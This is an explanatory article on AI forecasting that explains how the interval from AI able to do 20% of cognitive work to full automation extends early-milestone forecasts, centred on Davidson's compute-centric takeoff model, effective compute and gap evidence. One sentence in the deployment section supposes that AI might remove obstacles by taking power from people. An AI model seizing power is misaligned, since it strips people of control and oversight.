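# Partial-to-full automation intervals: extending forecasts of early AI milestones to dates for full automation

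## What the interval is and how it extends a forecast

A forecast of full automation is an estimate of when AI will be able to do all of some body of work, such as every cognitive task in the economy. Some forecasters first estimate the date of an earlier milestone, such as AI able to do 20% of the same work, and then add an estimate of how long AI will take to become able to do the other 80%. The time between the two milestones is the partial-to-full interval. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the best-known estimate of this interval, a median of about three years, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

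The sum itself is short:

date of full automation = date of partial automation + interval

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do 20% of cognitive work at the start of 2030 and thinks the rest will take three years. Full automation then falls at the start of 2033. With an interval of ten years, it falls in 2040. If the forecaster moves the early milestone to 2028 because of new evidence and nothing else changes, the dates become 2031 and 2038. "Automation" here refers to what AI could do, and employers may take much longer to hand the work over.

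The early milestone comes first because it is easier to date. It is nearer, so forecasters don't have to extrapolate present trends as far, and they can measure progress along the way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which is roughly the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In its mid-2026 update, the group dated that point by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that engineers get from AI, and the revenue of the leading AI company. The three extrapolations gave quite similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them and concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Still, each extrapolation starts from something observable today, while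 AI that can do everything is much further from anything now measured.

The same addition works with real figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI development, cites the group's estimate that going from the Automated Coder to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 1.5 years at full speed. Adding 1.5 years to the older median gives the first half of 2031, and adding it to the newer one gives around the end of 2029. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two forecasts come from different months and the 1.5-year estimate assumes that nobody slows development down.

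Splitting the forecast this way puts most of the difficulty into the interval, where a forecaster can argue about it separately. It does not make full automation easier to predict, and a year of error in the interval becomes a year of error in the final date.

### Years, FLOP and effective compute

An interval can be a number of years, based on expert judgement or the record of earlier technologies. It can also be an amount of computing that the forecaster must then convert into years, as in Davidson's estimate.

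A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Researchers describe the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model, by the total FLOP it uses. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. OOMs add when factors multiply, so a tenfold increase followed by a hundredfold increase is one plus two, or three, OOMs.

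Counting FLOP alone misses half of what has improved. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing, and forecasters fold that gain into a quantity they call effective compute. In Davidson's definition,

effective compute = software × physical compute

where "software" means the efficiency of the training algorithms compared with those of 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 physical FLOP counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. Physical compute in turn depends on how many FLOP a dollar buys and on how many dollars a developer spends, so the effective compute of the largest training run can grow through algorithms, chips or budgets.

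With this measure a forecaster can ask how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. That multiple is the effective compute gap; Davidson's own name for it is the effective FLOP gap. The step to years is then a division:

interval in years ≈ gap in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year

The time needed to cross a gap depends as much on the growth rate of effective compute as on the size of the gap. A gap of three OOMs takes three years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold every year, and six if it grows tenfold every two years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, reports that she and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas estimates based on data from 2020 to 2025 put the growth at 10.7-fold. The later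 estimate combines a 3.6-fold yearly increase in physical compute with a 3.0-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A four-OOM gap takes a little over seven years to cross at the slower rate and just under four at the faster one. Both calculations leave out any speed-up from AI doing part of the research, which Davidson does model and which raises the growth rate during the interval.

A weakness of effective compute is that it relies on a separate measure of capability, because calling one algorithm ten times as efficient as another requires judging that the two resulting models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project raised this point in its mid-2026 update, adding that it increasingly doubts that a single training-compute number determines capability. Its website now shows a benchmark-based index by default, but the underlying model still runs on effective compute. The index is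 a rescaling of the logarithm of effective compute, so the change affects the display more than the calculation.

### Davidson's headline numbers

Davidson's best guess for the gap is about four OOMs, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible and calls his evidence, which comes from machine learning and biology, weak. He converted the gap to years with the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI investment, research progress and automation. He ran it many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs from a range, and reports the resulting intervals as percentiles. A tenth of the runs gave an interval shorter than the 10th percentile, and half gave one shorter than the 50th percentile, or median.

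| Percentile | Simulated interval, 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (years) | Davidson's own view after adjustments (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson made the adjustments by eye to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in training and deploying AI, which the simulation does not represent well. The adjustments barely move the median but widen the range in both directions.

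The simulated interval has a median of about three years, with the 90th percentile almost ten years above the median and the 10th only about two years below it. If the early milestone is fixed at the start of 2030, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles put full automation in late 2030, late 2032 and mid-2042. A forecaster who adds only the median interval to the early date leaves out the long upper tail. In a real forecast, the early date is uncertain as well.

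### Two meanings of "takeoff"

Davidson calls his interval "takeoff". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had earlier used the word for the period from human-level AI to AI far above that level. Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (20%-AI), weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them (100%-AI). "Readily" means that the automation would meet conditions on profit, time and available computing power.

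Davidson chose the earlier stretch because he thinks the more important disagreement is about how long it takes to get from AI that falls short of humans but already has huge effects to AI that matches them. For the later stretch, he guesses that AI will take less than a year to go from doing essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional to very significantly surpassing people at them. Someone who interprets "a three-year takeoff" in Bostrom's sense will expect superintelligence about three years after human-level AI, while Davidson expects it within one year.

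The AI Futures Project uses the word in yet another sense, for the time after the Automated Coder. Its 1.5 years and Davidson's three are estimates of different quantities, because the two intervals start and end at different milestones.

### From Bio Anchors to the present models

The compute-based interval grew out of a forecast that had no interval. Cotra's (2020) draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually known as Bio Anchors, tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the world at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford that much.

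For the first question, she used the human brain as a guide. One of her six anchors was the computing a brain does between birth and age 32, which led to a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Another was all the computing done by nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She combined the anchors into one weighted distribution. For the second question, she projected the efficiency of algorithms, the price of computing and developers' willingness to spend. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

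Cotra's report discusses partial automation but does not use it to forecast the date. She thought that fairly simple models, trained on tasks with quick feedback, could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour or make it much more efficient, and she gave customer service and routine coding as examples. Her projection did not account for how such models might affect the pace of AI development.

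Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and placed 20%-AI at a lower level of compute. Between the two levels, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including tasks in AI research, while investment rises. His median year for full capability was 2043, against 2053 for Bio Anchors in his comparison. Part of the difference comes from AI's help with research. He also allowed for more spending on training and for using large amounts of compute to run trained AI systems.

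Davidson's model starts with the requirement for full automation and derives the earlier milestone from it. In his best-guess scenario, 100%-AI takes 10^36 effective FLOP, and subtracting the four-OOM gap puts 20%-AI at 10^32. A forecaster who starts from an early milestone applies the same gap in the other direction, from a starting date that may not match anything in Davidson's simulation.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, is built the same way. It uses Davidson's gap as the parameter that sets how fast automation spreads as compute grows. The automated share of tasks stays at its initial level until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. If the initial share is 20% and the gap is four OOMs, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. Epoch AI chose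 a linear increase for convenience and notes that the model could use any other curve.

The AI Futures Project kept effective compute and the feedback from AI to research but changed the milestones, which now mostly mark stages in the automation of AI research. It also now relies on the coding and revenue trends described above instead of using the brain as a guide to how much compute the first milestone needs.

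The method in this line of work has held up better than the dates it produced. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would follow compute, and traces most of her error to algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. Davidson's model had a similar error. When John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer figures, its date for full capability moved from 2043 to 2030. The interval also depends on those growth rates, so the three-year median reflects 2023 inputs.

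In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count Cotra's and Davidson's models among those now shaping expectations in research, industry and government. They also note that the field lacks past forecasts with known outcomes against which to calibrate such models.

### The order of work

To extend an early forecast, the forecaster first defines the body of work, the share of it that marks the start of the interval, and what counts as AI being able to do it. The forecaster then estimates how much harder it is to automate all of the work than that initial share, and converts the difference into years, first at the pace of human effort alone and then with AI's own contribution to research. Nobody has yet observed a complete interval of this kind, so the forecaster checks the estimate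 against current measurements, earlier waves of automation and expert opinion. The forecaster then adds the interval to the early date, carrying over the uncertainty in both, and tests how much the final date moves when the interval changes.

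## Defining partial and full automation

The meaning of "AI can do 20% of cognitive work" depends on which tasks the forecaster counts, how the forecaster weights them, and whether "can do" takes account of cost. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore place the start of the interval years apart.

### What counts as 20% of the work

Davidson's estimate covers only cognitive tasks. In the notes to his report for Open Philanthropy, he defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes almost all office work and much of a plumber's job: taking in what the problem looks and sounds like, choosing a repair, and deciding from second to second what to do next. Only the purely physical part is excluded. AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks could therefore direct a repair but not necessarily carry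 it out, and people could still have paid physical work even then.

Some tasks matter more than others, so Davidson weights them by pay. The full version of his study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the formula:

weight of a task = pay people earned while doing it in 2020 ÷ all pay people earned in 2020

A person's pay for a task is the time spent on it multiplied by their hourly wage. Davidson divides work into its smallest subtasks so that he doesn't have to account for AI that can do only part of a task.

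A forecaster could instead count tasks without weighting them, or count whole jobs. The three methods can produce very different results. For example, a firm might employ one engineer at $90 an hour and two clerks at $30 an hour each. The engineer spends half her time designing and half writing reports. The clerks spend half their time entering data and half answering the phone. The firm has four tasks, three jobs and an hourly wage bill of $150.

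| What AI can do | Share of tasks | Share of pay | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter data | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Enter data and answer the phone | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| All four tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of jobs automated stays at zero until AI can do everything a clerk does, and then it jumps. Real jobs also mix tasks that AI can do with tasks it can't. In its research on AI and the labour market, the AI company Anthropic gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in only a few.

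All three methods give 100% once AI can do everything, so the choice between them mainly changes when the interval starts. In the example, AI reaches 20% of pay as soon as it can enter data, but it doesn't reach 20% of jobs until it can answer the phone as well. Counting jobs gives a later start and a shorter interval. A forecaster who has a date for AI that can replace a fifth of all workers should therefore not add Davidson's three years to it, because his interval probably starts earlier.

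### Why the interval starts at 20%

Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as automating driving, that reveal little about its abilities elsewhere. He thinks AI might already be transforming the world by 50%, so an interval starting there would leave out much of the period he wants to study.

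He also translates the 20% into money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers:

$100 trillion × 50% × 20% = $10 trillion a year

At the start of the interval, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if employers used it wherever it was profitable. By the same calculation, each percentage point is worth about $0.5 trillion.

The $10 trillion figure is rough, and Davidson's notes for Open Philanthropy give reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It is somewhat too high because many of workers' tasks are partly physical. It may be too low because AI would be cheaper to run than the workers it replaced, would probably produce more, and would speed up investment and technical progress. The figure gives a sense of scale, but it is too imprecise for a forecaster to use it to determine whether AI has reached 18% or 22%.

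### From being able to do a task to doing it everywhere

"AI can do this task" can describe four different situations, and an interval between two dates makes sense only if both dates refer to the same one.

Davidson says AI can *readily* perform a task if organisations would profit from making the changes needed to use it and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. The weakest definition requires only that AI succeed at the task under favourable conditions, perhaps after people have spent years reorganising the work around it and preparing suitable inputs.

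Even then, there may not be enough computing power to run the AI at scale. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world's computers could run only one copy, almost everyone would keep working as before. For AI to readily *automate* a task, there must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses email as an example: if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. This requirement can also grow as automation proceeds, because people who no longer write emails may spend more time coding, which leaves more coding for AI to take over.

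Davidson finds that this last condition rarely matters much. In most of his simulations, ignoring the supply of computing power for running AI changes the interval by less than a year. The condition matters more if AI that can do everything needs relatively little training compute, because it could then arrive before there are enough chips to run it on the necessary scale. Forecasters who expect low training requirements therefore need to check this condition separately.

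Davidson assumes, rather than models, that AI will be cheaper than a person for each task. He bases this on a short calculation. When he wrote, renting a leading AI chip cost about $1 an hour, and a standard estimate put the human brain's computing power at about ten such chips. A brain's worth of computing therefore cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to fall. He concedes that heavy demand could push chip prices back up and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In the second case, he thinks forecasters should track when automation becomes profitable, because that date would be more informative than the date when AI can first do the task.

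#### Robots show how much cost can matter

Robots can already do far more physical work than they can do profitably. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. They can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, and they are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks.

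These percentages have different bases. In a South Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, 최 (2026) explains that physical tasks take up 46% of working time and that robots can do 74% of them, which gives the 34%. The 0.3% is also a share of all work, so it should be compared with the 34%. On that basis, robots can do roughly a hundred times as much work as they can do at a competitive price.

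Some of the robots' successes also depend heavily on the setting. The study separates tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, from tasks they can do in fairly orderly places such as warehouses or in unpredictable ones such as roads. Even when a robot can do a task, automating the work around it can be expensive. According to 최, robots with cameras and AI can weld, but automating the related work as well, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

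With a 20% threshold, whether the interval for all work has started depends on what "can do" means. Robots alone can already do tasks that make up more than 20% of working hours if they only have to manage each task in some setting, but they are far below 20% if they also have to be worth paying for. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for even 10% of tasks.

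This is weak evidence about the cost of cognitive automation, because a robot needs expensive machinery while a language model needs only computing power, which has been getting cheaper much faster than robots have. But it does show that forecasts that include physical work can't simply assume low costs.

#### Deployment takes longer

Davidson's three years cover only what AI could do. He expects actual use to take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, assuming that developers align AI so that it does what people intend. He says he isn't confident about this. The ten years also start later than the three, since employers will automate 20% of tasks only some time after AI can do them.

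Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030, and employers actually hand over that share of the work two years later. AI would then reach full capability around the start of 2033 but would not be doing nearly all the work until around 2042, so confusing the two dates would cause an error of about nine years.

Davidson expects human caution to cause much of the delay, although competition could limit it in strategically important fields. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers. He also thinks AI's economic impact could end up growing faster than its abilities did. If AI has little effect on the economy until it is well beyond human ability, it might then remove the obstacles itself, for example by speeding up deployment or by taking power from people.

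Economic growth is another measure of AI's actual impact. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes an interval from 5% to 20% annual growth in world output, well above the recent rate of about 3%. Statisticians already measure growth, so nobody would need to draw up a list of tasks. But growth may rise only long after AI gains important abilities, and shortages of buildings and machinery can limit it even when cognitive labour is plentiful. Davidson thinks the timing of AI's impact probably matters more than the timing of its abilities, yet he trusts his forecasts of abilities more because they need fewer assumptions about regulation, equipment and the effort of putting AI to use. But abilities across the whole economy are much harder to measure, and he admits that his percentages risk being artefacts of the model with no clear counterpart in the real world.

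### Why the interval is longer for AI research

Davidson also estimates the interval for the cognitive tasks in AI research, which here includes improving chips as well as algorithms. The simulated median is 4.3 years, compared with 2.9 years for the whole economy. This looks odd because many of his simulations assume that AI research is easier to automate.

This is because the two intervals start at different times. If AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy, AI can do 20% of its tasks first. At that point AI helps researchers only modestly, so progress is still fairly slow. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the wider economy, it may already be able to do 40% of those in AI research, as in one of Davidson's examples, or even most of them, so progress is much faster. The interval for AI research therefore includes the slow early years, some or all of which have passed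 before the interval for the economy starts.

An invented timeline shows how this can happen:

| | AI can do 20% | AI can do 100% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Start of 2028 | Start of 2032 | 4 years |
| Whole economy | Start of 2030 | Start of 2033 | 3 years |

The economy reaches both milestones later, but it takes less time to get from one to the other.

A forecaster therefore has to match the interval to the early milestone. Someone who has a date for AI that can do 20% of AI research should add the longer interval to get a date for the full automation of AI research. Full automation of the economy comes later. In the timeline above, five years pass between 20% of AI research and 100% of the economy, which is longer than either interval in the table. Neither of Davidson's two medians covers that period.

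### When the list of tasks changes

The tasks that make up a job change over time. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of how AI might affect the US economy by 2030, treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI may leave a task unchanged, help a worker do it or automate it, and it may also create new tasks. A nurse could lose some paperwork and gain the task of checking an AI system's advice. Davidson's weights stay fixed at 2020 values, so new tasks have no weight.

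Automation also changes the old tasks' share of total income. When a task becomes cheap, people usually buy more of it, but often not enough to make up for the lower price. Its share then falls, and a larger share goes to work that is still expensive because people have to do it. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

This difference can be large. Suppose the tasks that AI can now do earned $20 of every $100 of pay in 2020, and all other tasks earned $80. AI then does four times as much of the automated work as people did. Under Davidson's best guess for how poorly tasks substitute for one another, the price of that work falls to an eighth of its old level relative to other work. Four times the work at an eighth of the price earns half as much, or $10. The other tasks still earn $80, and people have also taken up new tasks that earn $10.

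| | Value in 2020 | Current value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | $20 | $10 |
| Other tasks from 2020 | $80 | $80 |
| New tasks that only people can do | – | $10 |
| Total | $100 | $100 |
| **Share AI can do** | **20%** | **10%** |

The same AI can do 20% of the work weighted by 2020 value but only 10% weighted by current value. In that case, the interval has begun on Davidson's definition but not for a forecaster who uses current values. AI's share by current value could also fall while its abilities improve, which is a good reason to fix the weights when tracking what AI can do. AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to the 20% mark for the same reason, since it can stay low where AI has made work cheap.

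Fixed weights cause more trouble at the other end of the interval. If AI learned to do every task on the 2020 list but none of the new ones, it would score 100%, although people would still have cognitive work to do and the Baumol effect would tend to move income towards that work. A forecaster who measures progress only against the old list could therefore announce full automation too early. Davidson largely avoids this problem by defining the endpoint more broadly, as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which would include tasks nobody had thought of in 2020.

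## Estimating how much harder full automation is

Davidson had to estimate the effective compute gap between two AI systems that didn't exist yet. He compared language models with one another, compared human brains with smaller brains, and considered how hard it is to automate only part of a job. These separate estimates range from half an order of magnitude to about eight, and his best guess is four.

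### Ceilings from the training requirement

If existing AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks, the gap has to be smaller than the distance from the largest training run so far to the training requirement. When Davidson wrote, the largest run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and his median for the training requirement was 10^36. The distance between them is about 11.5 OOMs. (His summary gives 7.5, which doesn't follow from those two figures.)

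Davidson lowers this ceiling by judging how far the AI of the time was from the 20% mark. He didn't think a 300-fold scale-up, to about 10^27 effective FLOP, would reach it, which leaves a gap of at most nine OOMs. The *Takeoff speeds report* also makes a crude extrapolation from the value AI added to the economy, which was doubling about every two years. In the same time, the largest training runs grew by one OOM. If AI could already do 1% of cognitive tasks, it needed a little over four doublings to reach 20%, and so a little over four OOMs. On that basis, Davidson puts 20%-AI above 3 × 10^28 effective FLOP, which lowers the ceiling to about 7.5 OOMs.

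These ceilings are only as reliable as the estimate of the training requirement. Davidson thinks this is the only input that matters more than the gap and is just as uncertain. If the requirement is 10^30 instead of 10^36, a starting point above 10^27 leaves a gap of less than three orders of magnitude.

The upper limit on the gap also falls as training runs grow. *GATE* puts the largest run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, that run was equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Someone who keeps the 10^36 requirement and thinks early-2025 AI couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks should therefore cap the gap at about eight OOMs.

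### What language models suggest

GPT-3's training run used about 100 times as much physical compute as that of its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson adds a factor of three for better algorithms. The result is a 300-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.5 OOMs. From using both models, he guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more improvements of that size to do all of them:

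2 × 2.5 OOMs = 5 OOMs

The full report lowers this to about four. Developers have since learned to balance model size better against the amount of training data (known as Chinchilla scaling), so the same improvement now takes less compute.

The weak point is the estimate of two OOMs, which rests on intuition. Davidson himself worries that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than they are. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison with a later model, also by intuition. He puts GPT-4 about two OOMs above GPT-3 and doubts that the improvement was as large as going from 20% to 100% of human jobs, which suggests a gap of more than two OOMs.

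The board game Go provides firmer numbers. The best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo, so crossing this human range took four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the range starts just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from the game, the figure is 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

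But a reviewer of Davidson's draft thinks comparisons within a single domain, such as Go, are the wrong kind of evidence. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, AI has already passed through the whole human range in some domains without entering it in others. The compute that takes AI from novice to champion in one domain therefore doesn't measure the gap between the easiest paid task and the hardest. As an estimate of that gap, it may be too high, because most of the human range in Go has no market value, or far too low, because it leaves out the differences between domains. This objection seems right, and it applies fully to Go but less to GPT-2 and GPT-3, since language covers a large part of cognitive work.

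Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how larger GPT models would score on a range of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The easiest benchmark passed 90% about four OOMs of training compute before the hardest in one version of his extrapolation, and about five in another. Davidson subtracts one OOM because one of the easy benchmarks closely resembles what the models do in training, and another for Chinchilla scaling. He then adds two because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while paid work varies much more in difficulty. His result is about five OOMs, including the two he added as a guess, with three as a soft minimum.

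Some tasks may also need a kind of training that takes more compute. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took roughly four OOMs more compute to train. If AI can learn some jobs from text but has to learn others as AlphaStar did, Davidson expects a gap of more than four OOMs. The reviewer points out that this difference could add to the one between benchmarks. The training compute for the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task might then differ by more than eight OOMs, although this matters only if people earn money from both.

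### Brain size in people and animals

The low estimates come from brains. Studies of brain volume and IQ led Davidson to conclude that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase contains about 24 such steps:

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

He thinks that raising someone's IQ from 45 to 155 would take them from being able to do less than 20% of economic tasks to nearly all of them. If a model ten times as large also needs ten times as much training data, training it takes 100 times as much compute, so the gap is two orders of magnitude.

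Other reasonable choices make the gap even smaller. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so the training data might not need to grow at all, which would leave a gap of one OOM. Measuring from an IQ of 70 to 125 halves the gap again, to half an OOM.

This calculation extends a weak correlation among ordinary people to brains ten times as large. It also treats AI as having the same mix of strengths as a person. Davidson himself points out that a very simple calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Alexander notes that language models write coherent, well-spelled essays, which many people of low ability can't do. Davidson raises his estimate to two or three OOMs to allow for this.

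Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a similar figure. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". Together these make a roughly tenfold difference in brain computing, which corresponds to a 100-fold difference in training compute, or two OOMs, under Chinchilla scaling. His blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which has almost the same title as his report, leaves out the software factor. A threefold larger model then takes about ten times the training compute, so the gap is one OOM.

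The comparison depends on how much paid work a chimpanzee could do if evolution had selected it for such work. Davidson doesn't find it crazy that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks under those conditions, and their much smaller brains imply a gap of four to six orders of magnitude (OOMs). He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible and settles on about three OOMs for animals overall. The estimate ranges from one to six OOMs depending on the animal chosen, so this method doesn't constrain the gap much.

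The reviewer adds that larger-brained species seem to learn for longer. Cats reach a certain stage of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, at about two weeks, and human babies reach it at about eight months. But the reviewer knows of no such pattern among people with brains of different sizes, so the assumption that training data grows with brain size may hold for chimpanzees but not for the IQ calculation.

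### Jobs that are hard to automate in part

The gap could also be small because 20% is harder to reach than it looks. Davidson gives the example of a presentation, which involves researching the topic and then planning, writing, checking and delivering the talk. AI that can write slides from a well-structured plan saves little time if someone first has to produce the plan in a form it can use. A task doesn't count towards the 20% if rearranging the work around AI would take too long or cost too much.

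He illustrates the effect with 100 basic tasks, of which every job needs 90. Employers can automate part of a job only once AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the 100 tasks in random order, almost no jobs can be partly automated until it has learned about 89 of them. It then becomes useful in nearly every job at about the same time, and it can do whole jobs soon afterwards because only the last tenth of the basic tasks remains.

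Davidson gives this argument as much weight as the differences between domains but doesn't quantify it. The size of the effect depends on the 80-task threshold, which he made up, and much real work is easier to divide than that implies. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, finds that the cost of bringing AI up to human accuracy rises so steeply that for most tasks worth automating, the cheapest arrangement leaves the hardest cases to people. Where this is so, partial automation becomes profitable well before full automation does, which widens the gap between them again.

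The reviewer makes a different objection, that delays in rearranging work aren't the same as a smaller gap. Both shorten the interval, but they could lead to very different patterns of progress within it, so the reviewer would prefer to model the delays directly.

### Training on long tasks

Cotra's Bio Anchors report introduced the idea of horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to work before it gets feedback it can learn from. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plans a construction project might have to wait months. If the model has to do more computation for each piece of feedback, the compute needed for training rises in proportion.

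A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, or 5.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and a year is about 30 million times as long as a second, or 7.5 OOMs. If AI can learn 20% of cognitive tasks from feedback every few seconds but needs feedback on month-long projects to learn the rest, the gap is more than five OOMs.

Davidson gives this argument little weight. He finds the concept debatable and doesn't know whether 20%-AI and 100%-AI would differ much in how they learn. He takes the argument more seriously if the training requirement is very high, because long feedback loops would be one of the more likely reasons for that.

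### From eight clues to one number

Davidson rates each kind of evidence from 1 to 5 according to how much weight he gives it. The estimates here come from his full report, where the estimate based on brains is slightly higher than the two OOMs in his summary.

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | Sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Lowers the ceiling | 3 |
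| Differences between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 |
| Training on long tasks | More than 5 | 2 |

He doesn't give a formula for combining them. A weighted average of the five numerical estimates comes to 4.2 OOMs, close to his best guess of four.

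The reviewer thinks averaging these figures is a mistake because several of them are lower bounds. The brain comparisons, for example, leave out AI's uneven strengths, so they give only a minimum for the gap. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least four, the answer is at least four, not three. On this reading, the evidence from different domains should carry the most weight, and four OOMs is probably too low. This is a good criticism of how Davidson uses the brain evidence, but it doesn't affect the argument from partial automation, which is actual evidence for a smaller gap.

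The best guess also depends on the training requirement. Davidson would choose two to three OOMs if the requirement were 10^30 and five to six if it were 10^38 or more. In his simulation, he redraws any combination of inputs that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and chip design. This rules out large gaps combined with low requirements and lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. A forecaster who uses the simulated three-year median therefore assumes a gap of 3.3 OOMs rather than four.

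### One scale of ability or many

Most of the disagreement about the gap is over whether ability lies on a single scale. If it does, and every task needs a certain amount of general intelligence, then AI that can do a fifth of human work is already close to the human range. People of very different ability have brains of similar size, so the rest of the range should take only one or two orders of magnitude.

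If AI's strengths differ from people's, it can reach 20% automation while it is still far below people in most respects, by doing the tasks that suit it. Economists would call this a comparative advantage, and Davidson lists many possible sources of it. A task may resemble what the model did in training, come with plenty of examples, benefit from a large memory or require constant attention. The answers may be easier to check than to produce, or mistakes may do little harm, as when drafting an email rather than driving.

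Davidson and the reviewer both use an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as water rising over it. Here, each piece of land is a task, its area is the task's economic value, and its height is how hard the task is for AI. The effective compute gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it. Estimating the gap from IQ evidence assumes that the land slopes gently and that the tasks hardest for people are also the highest. The reviewer suggests adding a second dimension for how hard a task is for machines compared with people. AI then has to master tasks that are hard in both ways, which should take more compute than progress along the human scale alone.

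The same reasoning weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. If chimpanzee brains grew, they would probably overtake human brains at almost everything at about the same time, because the two are built alike. AI is built differently and will probably become useful in many fields long before it matches people in all of them. The reviewer concedes that this isn't conclusive. People are slower than cheetahs but found ways to compensate, and AI that is far better than people at enough things might likewise make up for its weaknesses.

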